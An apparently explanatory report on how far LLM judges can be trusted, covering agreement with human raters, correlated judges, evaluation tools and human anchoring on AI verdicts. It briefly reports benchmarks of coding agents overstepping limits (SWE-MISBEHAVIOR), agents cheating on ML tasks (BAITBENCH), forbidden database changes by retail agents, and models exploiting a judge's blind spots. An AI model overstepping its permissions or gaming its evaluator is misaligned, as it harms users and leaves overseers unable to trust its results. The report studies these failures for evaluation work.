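| **GPT-4.1 mini** | 10 | 1 |
| **GPT-4.1 mini with the policy** | 11 | 0 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 9 | 4 |
| **GPT-4.1 with the policy** | 10 | 3 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 6 | 11 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy** | 0 | 40 |
| **Simple rule** | 0 | 2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer reasoning model, did better without the policy. When given the policy, it caught every forbidden change but also marked most of the correct episodes as failures.

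The rule has an unfair advantage because it is given whether each task calls for a change, which the judges have to work out. It also can't check what the change was. The annotators thought the agent had wrongly handled the decision to change the database in 53 episodes. The rule missed 29 of these, mostly because a change was due and the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. Still, a shop could easily list which kinds of request should lead to a refund and run the same check on its own logs.

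This judge agreed poorly with people. Im estimates that GPT-4.1 mini matched the human labels for whether the agent had handled the task correctly 58% of the time, while passing every episode would have matched them 57% of the time. Anyone who had validated it on these episodes would have rejected it. The danger that a judge will agree with people and still fail is greater where serious failures are rare. Agents made forbidden changes in only 0.8% of the retail episodes without added safeguards. A judge that missed all of them would lose less than a percentage point of agreement, and a random sample of 100 such episodes would contain none of them almost half the time.

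### When people agree and the judge doesn't

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports on two LLM judges that scored consistently but agreed poorly with people. Nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated with each other at 0.967 on average. The judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, are small enough to run on a personal computer, and their scores correlated with the human average at only 0.275 and 0.340. Disagreement among people can often excuse a judge's low agreement with them, but here the people agreed closely. When the judges scored each answer three times, they gave the same score all three times for 97.3% and 92.3% of the answers.

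The judges scored the answers too high, Llama by 23 points on average and Qwen by about 10. Both are old models, and the answers came from a version of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, so the correlations are weak evidence of what a modern judge would do. Human agreement was also unusually high for a task that included writing and reasoning, perhaps because many of the answers were obviously good or bad, in which case the judges did badly on easy cases.

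A judge can be perfectly consistent because it gives every item the same verdict. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six judges assessed 300 responses to requests for things like financial advice, along with translations of each response into five languages. GPT-4o mini, which had also written the responses, gave the same safety verdict every time in every language. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged most of the same responses unsafe.

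### A judge that is good at something else

A judge's agreement with people can vary by criterion. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents overstep their limits, compared three judges with the majority label of three people. Agreement was strong on questions such as whether the agent had read certain files, but weaker on whether it had followed its instructions. Judging the latter requires keeping track of everything the agent did across a long log.

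Judging research is harder still. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale and felt strongly confident about after the discussion.

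That left 92 pairs. To estimate how often another expert would agree with the label, the researchers took a score for each proposal from someone who hadn't discussed it with the original rater, and checked whether the proposal the label favored came out ahead. It did 77% of the time. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the label 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's accuracy is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models means little, but the gap between the models and the experts is harder to attribute to chance.

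Some of the models' errors came from irrelevant factors. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs where both proposals answered the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs.

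A judge that has agreed with human raters may not keep agreeing with them, even on the same task. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) kept the judge fixed and changed the agent it graded, and the judge's error rate changed too. In one comparison on an earlier version of the airline and retail benchmark, the judge confidently picked the worse of two agents.

### Several judges with the same blind spot

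One remedy is to use several judges and trust them when they agree, but its reliability depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes, and a unanimous vote doesn't show whether they do. Suppose each of three judges is right 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of items and all three are wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8%, so only about 1.5% of their unanimous verdicts are wrong. If they always make the same mistakes, they are always unanimous and 20% of their verdicts are wrong.

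Real judges seem to be a good way towards the second situation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine leading models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, using items that 100 people had labelled. The nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. A standard formula shows how this can happen. If every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ, then n judges are worth

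n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Nine judges are worth two when ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/ρ, or about 2.3, so buying more of them is nearly pointless. Cleverer ways of combining the votes didn't help much either: in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, established methods made up at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the correct answers.

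Agreement between judges can even be a sign that they are wrong. Balasubramanian, in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, considers judges whose tendency to agree depends on the right answer. For example, two judges might each be right 60% of the time, on good replies and bad ones alike. If they always give the same verdict on bad replies, they both pass 40% of them. If they disagree on good replies as often as their accuracy allows, they both pass only 20%. Two passes are then twice as likely for a bad reply as for a good one, but a majority vote would count them as evidence that the reply is good. Balasubramanian reports better results from a method that accounts for this dependence, but it still needs the judges to have some information that they don't share.

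Judges from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether agents cheat on machine-learning tasks, used one judge from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and they agreed on 93.6% of runs. The researchers then collected human labels for some runs, deliberately choosing difficult ones. The two judges gave the same clear verdict on 23 of the labelled runs. That verdict matched the human label on 18 of them, and both judges were wrong on the other five. The sample is too small and too selective to give an overall error rate.

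### Google's checks

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes how Google recommends auditing judges. A team should run the judge several times on the same output to see whether its scores are stable, and compare the judge with human experts using a statistic that corrects for chance. The team should also use more than one evaluator, either by giving each criterion its own judge or by running at least two different models and comparing their scores.

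The comparison with experts is the most valuable of these. GPT-4.1 mini would have easily passed the stability check on tau2-bench. Correcting for chance exposes judges that pass nearly everything, and this leniency is common. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that judges accepted over 96% of correct outputs but caught under 25% of wrong ones. Using a separate judge for each criterion is a sensible response to the near-identical scores on Arena-Hard Auto. When two models agree, the team learns less than it might think, so running both is useful mainly for finding the items they disagree on, which a person should look at.

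### Would a better sample be enough?

People who trust human agreement can reasonably reply that researchers found these failures by comparing judges with human labels, or with an answer key, on well-chosen items. TASTE itself reports an agreement rate. On this view, the critics have shown only that some teams validate their judges on the wrong samples, and a judge that agrees with people on the right sample can still be trusted.

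Such judges exist, even for the work of agents. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) compared a GPT-5.5 judge with human judgements on 941 decisions about how an agent had carried out 50 tasks. The judge and the humans agreed on about 96% of the decisions, with a kappa of 0.90. This is far better than anything GPT-4.1 mini achieved on tau2-bench. However, all the work came from a single agent, so the result may not hold for others.

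The answer also removes much of the conflict between the two views, because the validation sample can include a test of construct validity. Ruth could take 50 good replies and add a small error to each, such as a wrong number of days or a missing exception for sale items. She could take another 50 and change only the tone. The edits would take her perhaps an afternoon, and the team could use the judge's verdicts on them to make its own estimates of R and S. The team would learn much more about refund errors from this sample than from another 100 replies from the logs, most of which may contain none.

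But it tests only the failures Ruth thinks of. If it doesn't occur to her that the chatbot might promise a refund and then issue it twice, she won't include that case, and the agreement rate will look just as good.

Agreement with human labels also means little if the labels are unreliable. Im's two annotators met to agree on what counted as following the policy, then relabelled the episodes. They still gave the same label only 74% of the time, with a kappa of 0.31. No evaluator in the study did better on that question than a rule that labelled every episode compliant. Collecting more labels like these wouldn't show whether a judge can recognise a policy violation.

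Finally, a good sample can go out of date if the shop uses the judge's verdicts to decide which changes to the chatbot to keep. Chen and colleagues point out that a model trained on a judge's verdicts can exploit whatever the judge fails to distinguish. Errors that were rare when Ruth labelled her sample could then become common because the judge misses them.

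## The case for showing users agreement and reasons item by item

An agreement rate describes the judge as a whole, but Tom decides about one reply at a time. Knowing that Ruth agrees with 85% of the verdicts doesn't help him find the other 15%. Several groups have therefore built tools that let a user grade a sample of outputs, see where the judge's verdicts differ from the user's own, and read the judge's explanations. The user can then rewrite the criterion or learn which verdicts to discount.

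These designers think users should base their trust on checking the judge on their own material rather than on a published figure. A disagreement can mean that the judge made a mistake, that the criterion is unclear or that the user was careless, and someone who reads the item can often tell which. Users can also learn which kinds of cases to trust the judge with. For example, if Ruth finds that the judge overlooks the special rules for sale items, the shop can have a person grade those replies and leave the rest to the judge.

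### Grading a sample

*Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) describes EvaluLLM, an early tool of this kind that helps people choose between language models. On the first screen, the user enters a task, picks the models to compare and describes a good output in a text box, which the designers left empty to see what people would write. The judge then compares the models' outputs in pairs, and a summary screen ranks the models by how often they win.

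The user can check this ranking on a third screen by picking the best output for several inputs. The tool hides which model wrote each output so a model's reputation can't influence the choice. It then adds an agreement rate to the summary, based on how often the user and the judge preferred the same output. The judge's reasons appear beside each comparison to help the user decide whether to accept the result or change the settings and start again.

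Pan and colleagues interviewed eight practitioners while they used the tool to find the best model for writing news headlines. The practitioners wanted to watch the agreement rate change as they graded. "Tell me when to quit," one said. Another would have adjusted the judge until it agreed well enough on a small sample "and then let it go wild" on the rest. They also asked for separate results on each criterion and for the exact prompt that the judge received. One noticed that the same model always seemed to come first and wondered whether the tool ever swapped the order.

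It's hard to use one agreement rate to tell someone when to quit, because some mistakes matter more than others. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports two kinds of mistake separately. The paper's tool, EvalGen, starts from the prompt a developer has written for an AI system. GPT-4 suggests criteria for the system's outputs, and the developer edits them. For each criterion, GPT-4 then writes several possible checks, either short programs (better for counting words, for example) or prompts for an LLM judge (better for assessing tone).

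Writing and running the checks takes a while, and the developer spends the wait marking outputs good or bad. EvalGen uses these grades to choose the best check for each criterion. It then shows a "report card" with two main figures:

coverage = bad outputs that fail at least one check / all bad outputs

false failure rate = good outputs that fail at least one check / all good outputs

Shankar and colleagues combine them into a single alignment score, which is low if either figure is poor:

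alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) / (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

Ruth failed 49 of the shop's 100 replies, and the judge failed 42 of those, so its coverage is 42/49, or 0.86. She passed the other 51, of which the judge failed 8, so its false failure rate is 8/51, or 0.16. The alignment score is 0.85.

Suppose the team adds a program that fails every reply longer than 150 words. It catches 3 of the 7 bad replies the judge missed, but it fails 6 good replies the judge passed. Coverage rises to 45/49, or 0.92, and the false failure rate rises to 14/51, or 0.27. The alignment score falls to 0.81, so by this measure the team should drop the program. But if a wrong promise about a refund costs the shop far more than rechecking a good reply, the team might reasonably keep it. Some of EvalGen's users wanted to make this choice separately for each criterion, with a stricter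 limit on false failures for some than for others.

The report card can also show people when not to rely on their checks. Shankar and colleagues tested EvalGen on two sets of outputs that they had graded themselves, and gave the tool 16 grades from each. On product descriptions, its four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, while a fully automatic method that chose its own criteria needed nine checks to catch 49%. Both methods wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. On notes from medical consultations, both caught only a third of the bad outputs. The checks came from models that are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. But a developer who saw only a set of plausible checks would not have known how many errors they missed.

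Nine practitioners also tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. After seeing the report card, they could open a table showing the result of every check on all 100 outputs, including those they hadn't graded. All but one looked mainly at outputs that had failed a check. This helps find false failures, but it can't reveal bad outputs that passed every check. At the shop, these outputs are the replies that give customers wrong information about refunds. If a tool lets people choose what to inspect, they may never look for its most serious mistakes.

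### Criteria that change during grading

So far, this assumes that Ruth knows what she wants before she starts grading, but Shankar and colleagues found that people often don't. As one of their participants said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The nine practitioners in their study were checking whether a model had picked out well-known people and things from tweets. Two of them at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most items were proper nouns. Others realized they hadn't decided how to treat hashtags. If a tweet contained "#Nike", for example, one person was happy for the model to list Nike and another wasn't.

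Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Five of the nine participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. One participant twice marked an output bad to be consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was bad. People who had chosen their criteria before grading anything sometimes regretted it, and one thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

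People may recognize a bad output but be unable to say what is wrong with it. Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues observed this in *MetricMate* when they showed six people 50 patients' messages to a hospital chatbot, along with its replies. Their tool lets users sort examples into groups before writing any criteria. It then suggests criteria that might explain the groups and breaks each one into narrower tests, with examples that pass and fail. For example, a vague criterion such as friendliness might become a test of whether the reply contains a greeting.

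But examples can't settle a disagreement about what the criterion should be. One of the six people thought the chatbot wasted time by saying it was sorry a patient felt unwell, while two others valued this as a sign of empathy. The differences were just as large among 15 practitioners at IBM who tested EvalAssist, the tool described by Ashktorab and colleagues. They had to write a criterion for whether an invitation to an office Christmas party was inclusive, and no judge could agree with all of them. Some required the invitation to mention many cultures' holidays, others didn't want it to mention any culture, and one decided that inclusiveness meant keeping gifts under $40.

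Criteria drift makes an agreement rate harder to interpret. Ruth's first 20 grades may follow a different rule from her last 20, so the judge could disagree with an early grade and still be right by her current rule. She should go back over her early grades once she has settled on a rule. But drift isn't always an improvement. The people who relaxed their rule about proper nouns did so after seeing how the model behaved. Ruth shouldn't treat a refund policy that way, for example by deciding that the exception for sale items is optional because the chatbot often omits it.

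Users can also fit a criterion too closely to the examples in front of them. In the EvalAssist study, the most common revision in direct assessment was to make the criterion more specific (37% of changes). One participant, working with an article about an auction, ended up requiring a summary to describe a dress worn by Vivien Leigh and give the price and date. This criterion might work well for that article, but it would fail every summary of any other.

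The same problem affects the agreement rate. If Ruth rewords the criterion until the judge matches her on 95 of the 100 replies, she has partly adapted it to those replies. She needs to grade some new replies to find out how often the judge will agree with her on the rest of the logs.

### Reading the judge's reasons

Beside each verdict, EvalAssist shows a summary of the assessment that its judge wrote first. Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) explain in *EvalAssist: LLM-as-a-Judge Simplified* that the tool computes how likely the model is to continue from its assessment with each permitted answer, then picks the most likely one instead of having the judge write the verdict. This guarantees a verdict from the user's list, and the probabilities roughly indicate the judge's certainty. Users can also switch to a different judge model, which is useful because no single model was best on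 every task the researchers tried.

The warning for position bias appeared in 35% of the study's evaluations. Users found it helpful, mostly because it prompted them to simplify or rephrase the criterion. The absence of a warning is weaker evidence that a verdict is right, because a judge can make the same mistake whatever order the answers are in.

The 15 practitioners each completed six tasks, three with direct assessment and three with pairwise comparison, and revised their criteria until they were satisfied. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the explanations about 0.7 points more helpful in direct assessment. The screen layout may partly explain this. Direct assessment showed the explanation next to the verdict, while in pairwise comparison users had to click on a result and then read a separate explanation for each pair, and some never noticed them.

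Trust in the judge didn't differ measurably between the two methods, but people's comments suggest that explanations affected it. One participant "didn't trust fully in the beginning, but the explanations helped". Another thought the judge was more accurate than they were and had found gaps in their quick assessment. A third complained that the model was "opinionated" and hadn't applied their criterion. People also used the explanations to improve their criteria, though one explanation showed a participant a problem that rewording wouldn't fix.

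After reading the judge's explanation, some users changed the verdict they had expected. This is reasonable if the explanation pointed out something they had missed but a mistake if it was merely convincing, and it isn't clear how often each happened. Either way, the agreement shown on the screen rises even though the judge hasn't improved. The explanation also may not describe what produced the verdict, and seeing a verdict before grading can pull a person's own grade towards it.

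Explanations can also be tedious to check. If the judge calls a long reply unclear, the user has to find the unclear part. *EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by attaching each judgement to particular words. The judge picks out the passages that matter for a criterion, gives each a short label for what it does, and marks it positive or negative. The score is the share of passages that it marks positive. For example, an explanation of the immune system for a young child might describe cells as soldiers with microscopic guns. The judge could mark this passage positive for engagement but negative for suitability because it uses images of war.

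Evalet highlights positive passages in green and negative ones in orange, and users can click on a passage to see the judge's reason. A second screen maps the passages from all the outputs, grouped by what they do rather than by their wording, which helps users check whether the judge treats similar passages alike. In the researchers' example, a developer opens a group of advertising slogans that use wordplay. The judge has approved the metaphor in "Illuminate your next chapter" but marked down "Calm is just a drop away!" as unoriginal. The developer realises that the criterion includes no guidance on judging wordplay. She can then add passages as positive or negative examples, or tell the judge to ignore passages of that kind.

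Kim and colleagues had ten people with experience of language models use Evalet and a version of it that gave only one overall explanation for each output. The participants had 15 minutes with each version to find problems in a set of short horror stories or advertisements, and in the judge's evaluations of them. On average, they listed 3.4 problems with the evaluations when they used Evalet and 2.3 with the other version. With Evalet, they didn't list more problems with the stories and advertisements, but they felt more able to fix the ones they had found.

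People also seemed to read the judge's reasons more carefully when these were short and referred to a particular passage. With the overall explanations, one participant moved on if the score was 100% and the summary seemed sensible. Another didn't trust the explanations and ignored them. The first participant said that with Evalet they didn't have more trust, but it was "easier to verify my trust". This is close to what calibrated trust requires, though it is only one person's impression.

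Finding a problem with the judge didn't always help people fix it. Kim and colleagues gave participants two known faults in the evaluations, then tested the criteria the participants revised on new examples. For advertisements, the revisions fixed 77% of the test cases with Evalet and 73% with the other version. For horror stories, they fixed 25% with Evalet and 38% with the other version. Only five people did each task with each version, so these differences are uncertain. Kim and colleagues think Evalet did worse on the stories because people had to add a whole passage as an example, even when they objected to only one phrase.

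A more basic weakness of highlighting is that users may not notice errors the judge missed. In a test on passages where people had already marked the errors, Evalet's judge found about 90% of them. The remaining 10% would look like ordinary text. Omissions are even harder to show because there are no words to highlight, as when the chatbot doesn't mention that sale items don't qualify for a refund.

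Judging passages separately can also obscure the meaning of the whole text. When the question was how to stab a balloon to make it pop, the judge marked several harmless sentences as dangerous. Participants also said they sometimes lost track of a story's overall structure. Kim and colleagues recommend using both kinds of explanation.

### What the studies measured

These studies give designers a good idea of what people like and where they get stuck, but much less evidence on whether people end up trusting the right verdicts.

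| Tool | Participants | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **EvaluLLM** | 8 | Interviews about needs and difficulties |
| **EvalGen** | 9 | Observation, interviews and ratings of how well the checks matched people's grades |
| **EvalAssist** | 15 | Changes to criteria, final agreement with the judge, and ratings of trust and explanations |
| **MetricMate** | 6 | Interviews and comments on an early design |
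| **Evalet** | 10 | Problems found, confidence in fixing them, and success in correcting the judge |

Even the evidence on what people like is mixed. EvalGen's users rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well its checks matched their grades. The ratings ranged from 1 to 6, with a median of 4. The EvalAssist paper concludes that users and the judge agreed more in direct assessment, but the only difference in agreement it reports is a marginal one between tasks.

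The strongest result for this view is probably Evalet's 48%. But Evalet counted an evaluation as a problem if the participant disagreed with it or thought it was inconsistent, and the participant could have been wrong. Suppose a judge grades 100 replies and gets 15 wrong. With the old screen, Tom overrules 10 verdicts, all of them wrong, so 95 replies end up with the correct grade. With a new screen, he overrules 20 verdicts, but only 12 of them were wrong, so 89 replies end up with the correct grade.

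None of these five studies tested whether people accepted right verdicts and rejected wrong ones. Controlled experiments on AI advice have tested this, so they are a better guide to whether explanations help people catch mistakes.

The designers could fairly answer that their tools are for building a judge, and that someone building one benefits from finding disagreements even if some turn out to be their own mistakes. EvalGen's results on product descriptions support this, because letting a person choose the criteria led to checks that caught more bad outputs without failing more good ones. At the shop, Ruth would choose the criteria, and Tom would mostly receive verdicts from a judge she had already adjusted. Nearly all the people in these studies were engineers, data scientists or researchers working on the criteria themselves, so a screen that suits Ruth may not suit Tom.

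### A display for the shop

The shop could combine several of these ideas in one display. No one has tested this design, but each part responds to a problem the studies found.

The top of the screen would show how often Ruth agreed with the judge. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which show how far the true rate could plausibly be from the sample rate.

| Judge's verdict | Ruth agreed | Plausible range |
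|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | 43 of 50 | 74% to 93% |
| **Fail** | 42 of 50 | 71% to 92% |
| **All verdicts** | 85 of 100 | 77% to 91% |

The counts make Tom less likely to read too much into a small sample. The display separates passes from fails because Tom sees the verdict and wants to know how far to believe it. EvalGen's coverage instead measures how many of the bad replies the judge catches, which is more useful to Ruth when she is deciding whether to change the criterion.

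Ruth should grade a random sample of recent replies for this part of the display. EvalGen instead alternates between outputs that are likely bad and likely good according to its checks. In the researchers' tests, this gave steadier results than random sampling when a user graded only 16 outputs. Alternating is a sensible way to find mistakes quickly, but the agreement rate on outputs chosen this way could be quite different from the rate on ordinary replies.

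Below the counts, the display would group the 15 disagreements by Ruth's reason for her grade.

| Ruth's reason | Judge passed, Ruth failed | Judge failed, Ruth passed | What the team could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The reply omits the rule for sale items** | 4 | 0 | Add the rule to the judge's prompt |
| **The reply gives the wrong number of days** | 2 | 0 | Check the number with a program |
| **The reply ignores a second question** | 1 | 0 | Mention this in the criterion |
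| **The reply is short but complete** | 0 | 5 | Tell the judge not to penalise short replies |
| **The reply paraphrases the policy correctly** | 0 | 2 | Add an example to the prompt |
| **Ruth made a mistake** | 0 | 1 | Correct her grade |

The table has a separate column for the judge's wrong passes, so that people don't look only at the replies it failed. It also shows that the two kinds of disagreement have different causes. A stricter judge might catch more of the errors about sale items, but it would probably fail even more of the short replies.

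When Ruth corrects her own mistake, the display should keep her original grade and show both totals, 85 before the correction and 86 after it. Otherwise the agreement rate could rise because she is giving in to the judge's explanations, and nobody would notice. If the team changes the prompt, the display should label these counts as the old version's until Ruth has graded some new replies.

The table doesn't show how common each kind of reply is. If only 9 of the 100 replies were about sale items, the judge was wrong on 4 of those 9, far worse than its overall record. The plausible range for its error rate on these replies is wide, from 19% to 73%, and the true rate may be lower than 4 in 9 because the team picked out this group after seeing the mistakes. Ruth could grade another 30 replies about sale items to get a better estimate. Until she has, it would be safer for a person to check every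 reply about sale items.

Tom would spend most of his time on a third part of the display, which shows one reply at a time. Suppose a customer asks how to return a coat she bought in a sale. The chatbot tells her she can return any item within 30 days for a full refund. The shop gives only store credit for sale items, so the reply is wrong, but the judge passed it.

| Part of the screen | What Tom sees | What it is for |
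|---|---|---|
| **Verdict** | Pass, with the permitted answers in either order | Shows whether the order affected the verdict |
| **Explanation** | The reply answers the question and gives the correct time limit | Gives the judge's stated reason |
| **Highlighted words** | "within 30 days" | Shows which part of the reply the explanation is about |
| **Shop policy** | Refunds within 30 days, but store credit for sale items | Lets Tom check the reply for himself |
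| **Past record** | The judge was wrong on 4 of 9 replies about sale items | Warns Tom about this kind of reply |

Everything in the explanation is true, and the highlighted words support it. Tom could read both carefully and still accept the verdict, because neither mentions sale items. The policy and the past record give him a chance of catching the mistake. The policy is probably more important, since the record only covers kinds of mistake that Ruth has already found.

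The team could also use this screen to collect the evidence that the studies lack. It could add to Tom's queue some replies that Ruth has already graded, without telling him which ones, and have him grade each one before he sees the verdict. After a few weeks, the team would know how many right verdicts he had accepted and how many wrong ones he had overruled.

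## The case for rating before seeing the judge's verdict

A rater who sees the judge's verdict before grading a reply may shift their grade towards it. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it can happen even when the value people have seen is uninformative. Some researchers therefore want people to rate first and see the verdict afterwards, if at all. Otherwise, they argue, the agreement rate partly measures the verdict's influence on the raters.

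Suppose Ruth grades 100 new replies, harder than the last batch, and would agree with the judge on 70 of them if she worked alone. The tool shows her each verdict first, and she gives way on a third of the 30 replies where she would have disagreed. She now records 80% agreement, although the judge is no better than before. In general, if a is the unaided agreement rate and g is the share of disagreements on which the rater gives way, then

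recorded agreement = a + g(1 − a)

which here is 0.70 + 1/3 × 0.30 = 0.80. The team sees only the 0.80. An unaided rate of 0.60 would produce the same figure if Ruth gave way half the time, so nobody can work out the true rate without having her grade some replies blind.

Seeing the judge's verdict first also raises agreement between human raters. Suppose Dev, like Ruth, would agree with the judge on 70 of 100 replies, and his disagreements with it are unrelated to hers. With pass or fail grades, Ruth and Dev would agree with each other on 58% of replies if they worked alone, and on 68% if each switched to the judge's grade in a third of their disagreements with it. The team would then find higher agreement both between the judge and people and among people, but only because the raters deferred to the judge.

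### How far people follow suggestions

In practice, people can defer much more than a third of the time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) describes an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers made over 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. For each quote, five people chose which of 20 labels applied, such as "Family & Friends" if relatives had influenced the speaker's decision.

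One group worked without help. The others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 in one of three formats: a list under the quote, the same list with a note that it came from AI, or highlighting on the answer form. The researchers compared GPT-4's labels with the ones people chose in each group.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggested labels that at least 3 of 5 people applied** | 40% | 81–87% |
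| **Suggested labels that at least 4 of 5 applied** | 24% | 56–65% |
| **Suggested labels that all 5 applied** | 8% | 28–38% |
| **Average time per quote** | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

On these figures, the majority of people who saw the suggestions accepted more than two-thirds of those that an unaided majority would have left out. When the researchers treated the unaided majority's labels as correct, GPT-4 had an average F1 score of 0.47. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model applies most of the correct labels and few others. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.79 when compared with the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as a list. The score for Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when its labels were compared with those of people who had seen its own suggestions.

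The suggestions also changed the apparent findings about New Yorkers. People who saw GPT-4's list found 19 quotes in which the speaker had based a health decision on data, compared with 4 for people who worked unaided.

People who saw suggestions were no faster, though they had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They reported understanding the task better and feeling more confident, but they did no better on a few easy questions that checked their understanding. Their confidence is therefore weak evidence that their labels improved.

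Some of the labels may still have improved. With 20 labels to consider, a rater can easily overlook one that applies, and the unaided crowdworkers didn't agree closely with each other. The study had no independent correct answers, so it can't show how many of the extra labels were right. Either way, a team can't use such labels to measure GPT-4, because the score rose by 0.32 while GPT-4's answers stayed the same.

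On tasks with correct answers, people sometimes follow advice into errors they would rarely make alone. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified images by their mix of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI system gave wrong advice whenever 60% of the cells were dark. People without advice misclassified 4% of these images, while people with it misclassified 35%, or 32% if they had been warned that the system could be wrong.

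Experienced raters may be harder to sway. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) worked with professional assessors at NIST, the US standards agency, who grade how well passages of text answer a search query. An LLM first removed the passages it graded as irrelevant. The assessors rejected about 28% of the remaining passages as irrelevant when they couldn't see the LLM's grades, and about 24% when they could. The two conditions used different queries, so anchoring may not explain even this small gap.

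The design of the screen also matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. The half who had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one rejected fewer than the other half. If Tom can accept a verdict with one click but has to write a reason for overruling it, he will probably overrule too few. People caught 82% of errors where a digit was wrong, but 31% of errors that they could recognise only by applying the rules in the instructions. The judge's mistakes about sale items are of the second kind. The study had no group that worked without suggestions, so people might have missed many of these errors anyway.

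### Committing before the reveal

One remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI system's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a term from medicine for measures, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, that interrupt a doctor's quick judgement. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing with AI advice before LLM judges existed. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave suggestions and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time.

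In the ordinary designs, people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The first forcing design had people answer first and then let them revise their answer, the second made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right ingredient, all meals** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
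| **Right ingredient when the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Followed the AI when it was wrong** | – | 64% | 48% |
| **How complex the system seemed (1 to 5)** | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points under Buçinca and colleagues' looser definition, which counts every acceptance of a wrong suggestion. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that accuracy fell slightly when the suggestion was right, from 72% to about 67%. The three forcing designs didn't differ measurably, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

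People found the forcing designs more complex. They also liked and trusted these designs slightly less on average, but those differences could be due to chance. The drop in liking and trust was clearer among people who enjoy demanding mental work, who also benefited most from the designs. A team that adopted one of these designs might get complaints from its most careful graders.

A later study suggests that judging a case before seeing an AI's assessment protects people's initial answers from the AI's errors much better than their final ones. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge from witness statements how likely it was that three defendants were guilty. A supposed AI system also assessed each defendant, and its assessment of the last one was wrong. In that case, 66% of the people who judged before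 seeing the assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it. But once the first group had seen the wrong assessment and could change their answers, only 43% were right. In a second experiment with 260 people and nine cases, judging first again made initial judgements more accurate but made no measurable difference to the final ones.

In the first experiment, only 17% of people accepted the AI's mistake, while 45% settled on a "medium" probability of guilt, which was neither the AI's answer nor the right one. Even a verdict Ruth rejects can make her less sure of a correct grade, which is another reason to keep her original grade on record.

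### Writing down what matters

Rating blind is also hard work. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) compares three ways of involving people. They can correct the judge's proposals, which exposes them to anchoring. They can rate outputs blind, which avoids anchoring but leaves them to work through long answers and complicated criteria without help. Or they can write down what information a good answer should contain, so that the judge only has to look for it.

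Dietz prefers this last method. She describes the weaknesses of the other two with terms from the catalogue in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025). The "rubber-stamp effect" occurs when people trust the judge too readily, and "black-box labeling" means giving something complicated a single score that is hard to interpret. Dietz's essay *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* (University of New Hampshire) makes the same case to developers. But it overstates the evidence when it cites Agudo and colleagues as finding that people who see the AI's assessment first usually agree with it blindly.

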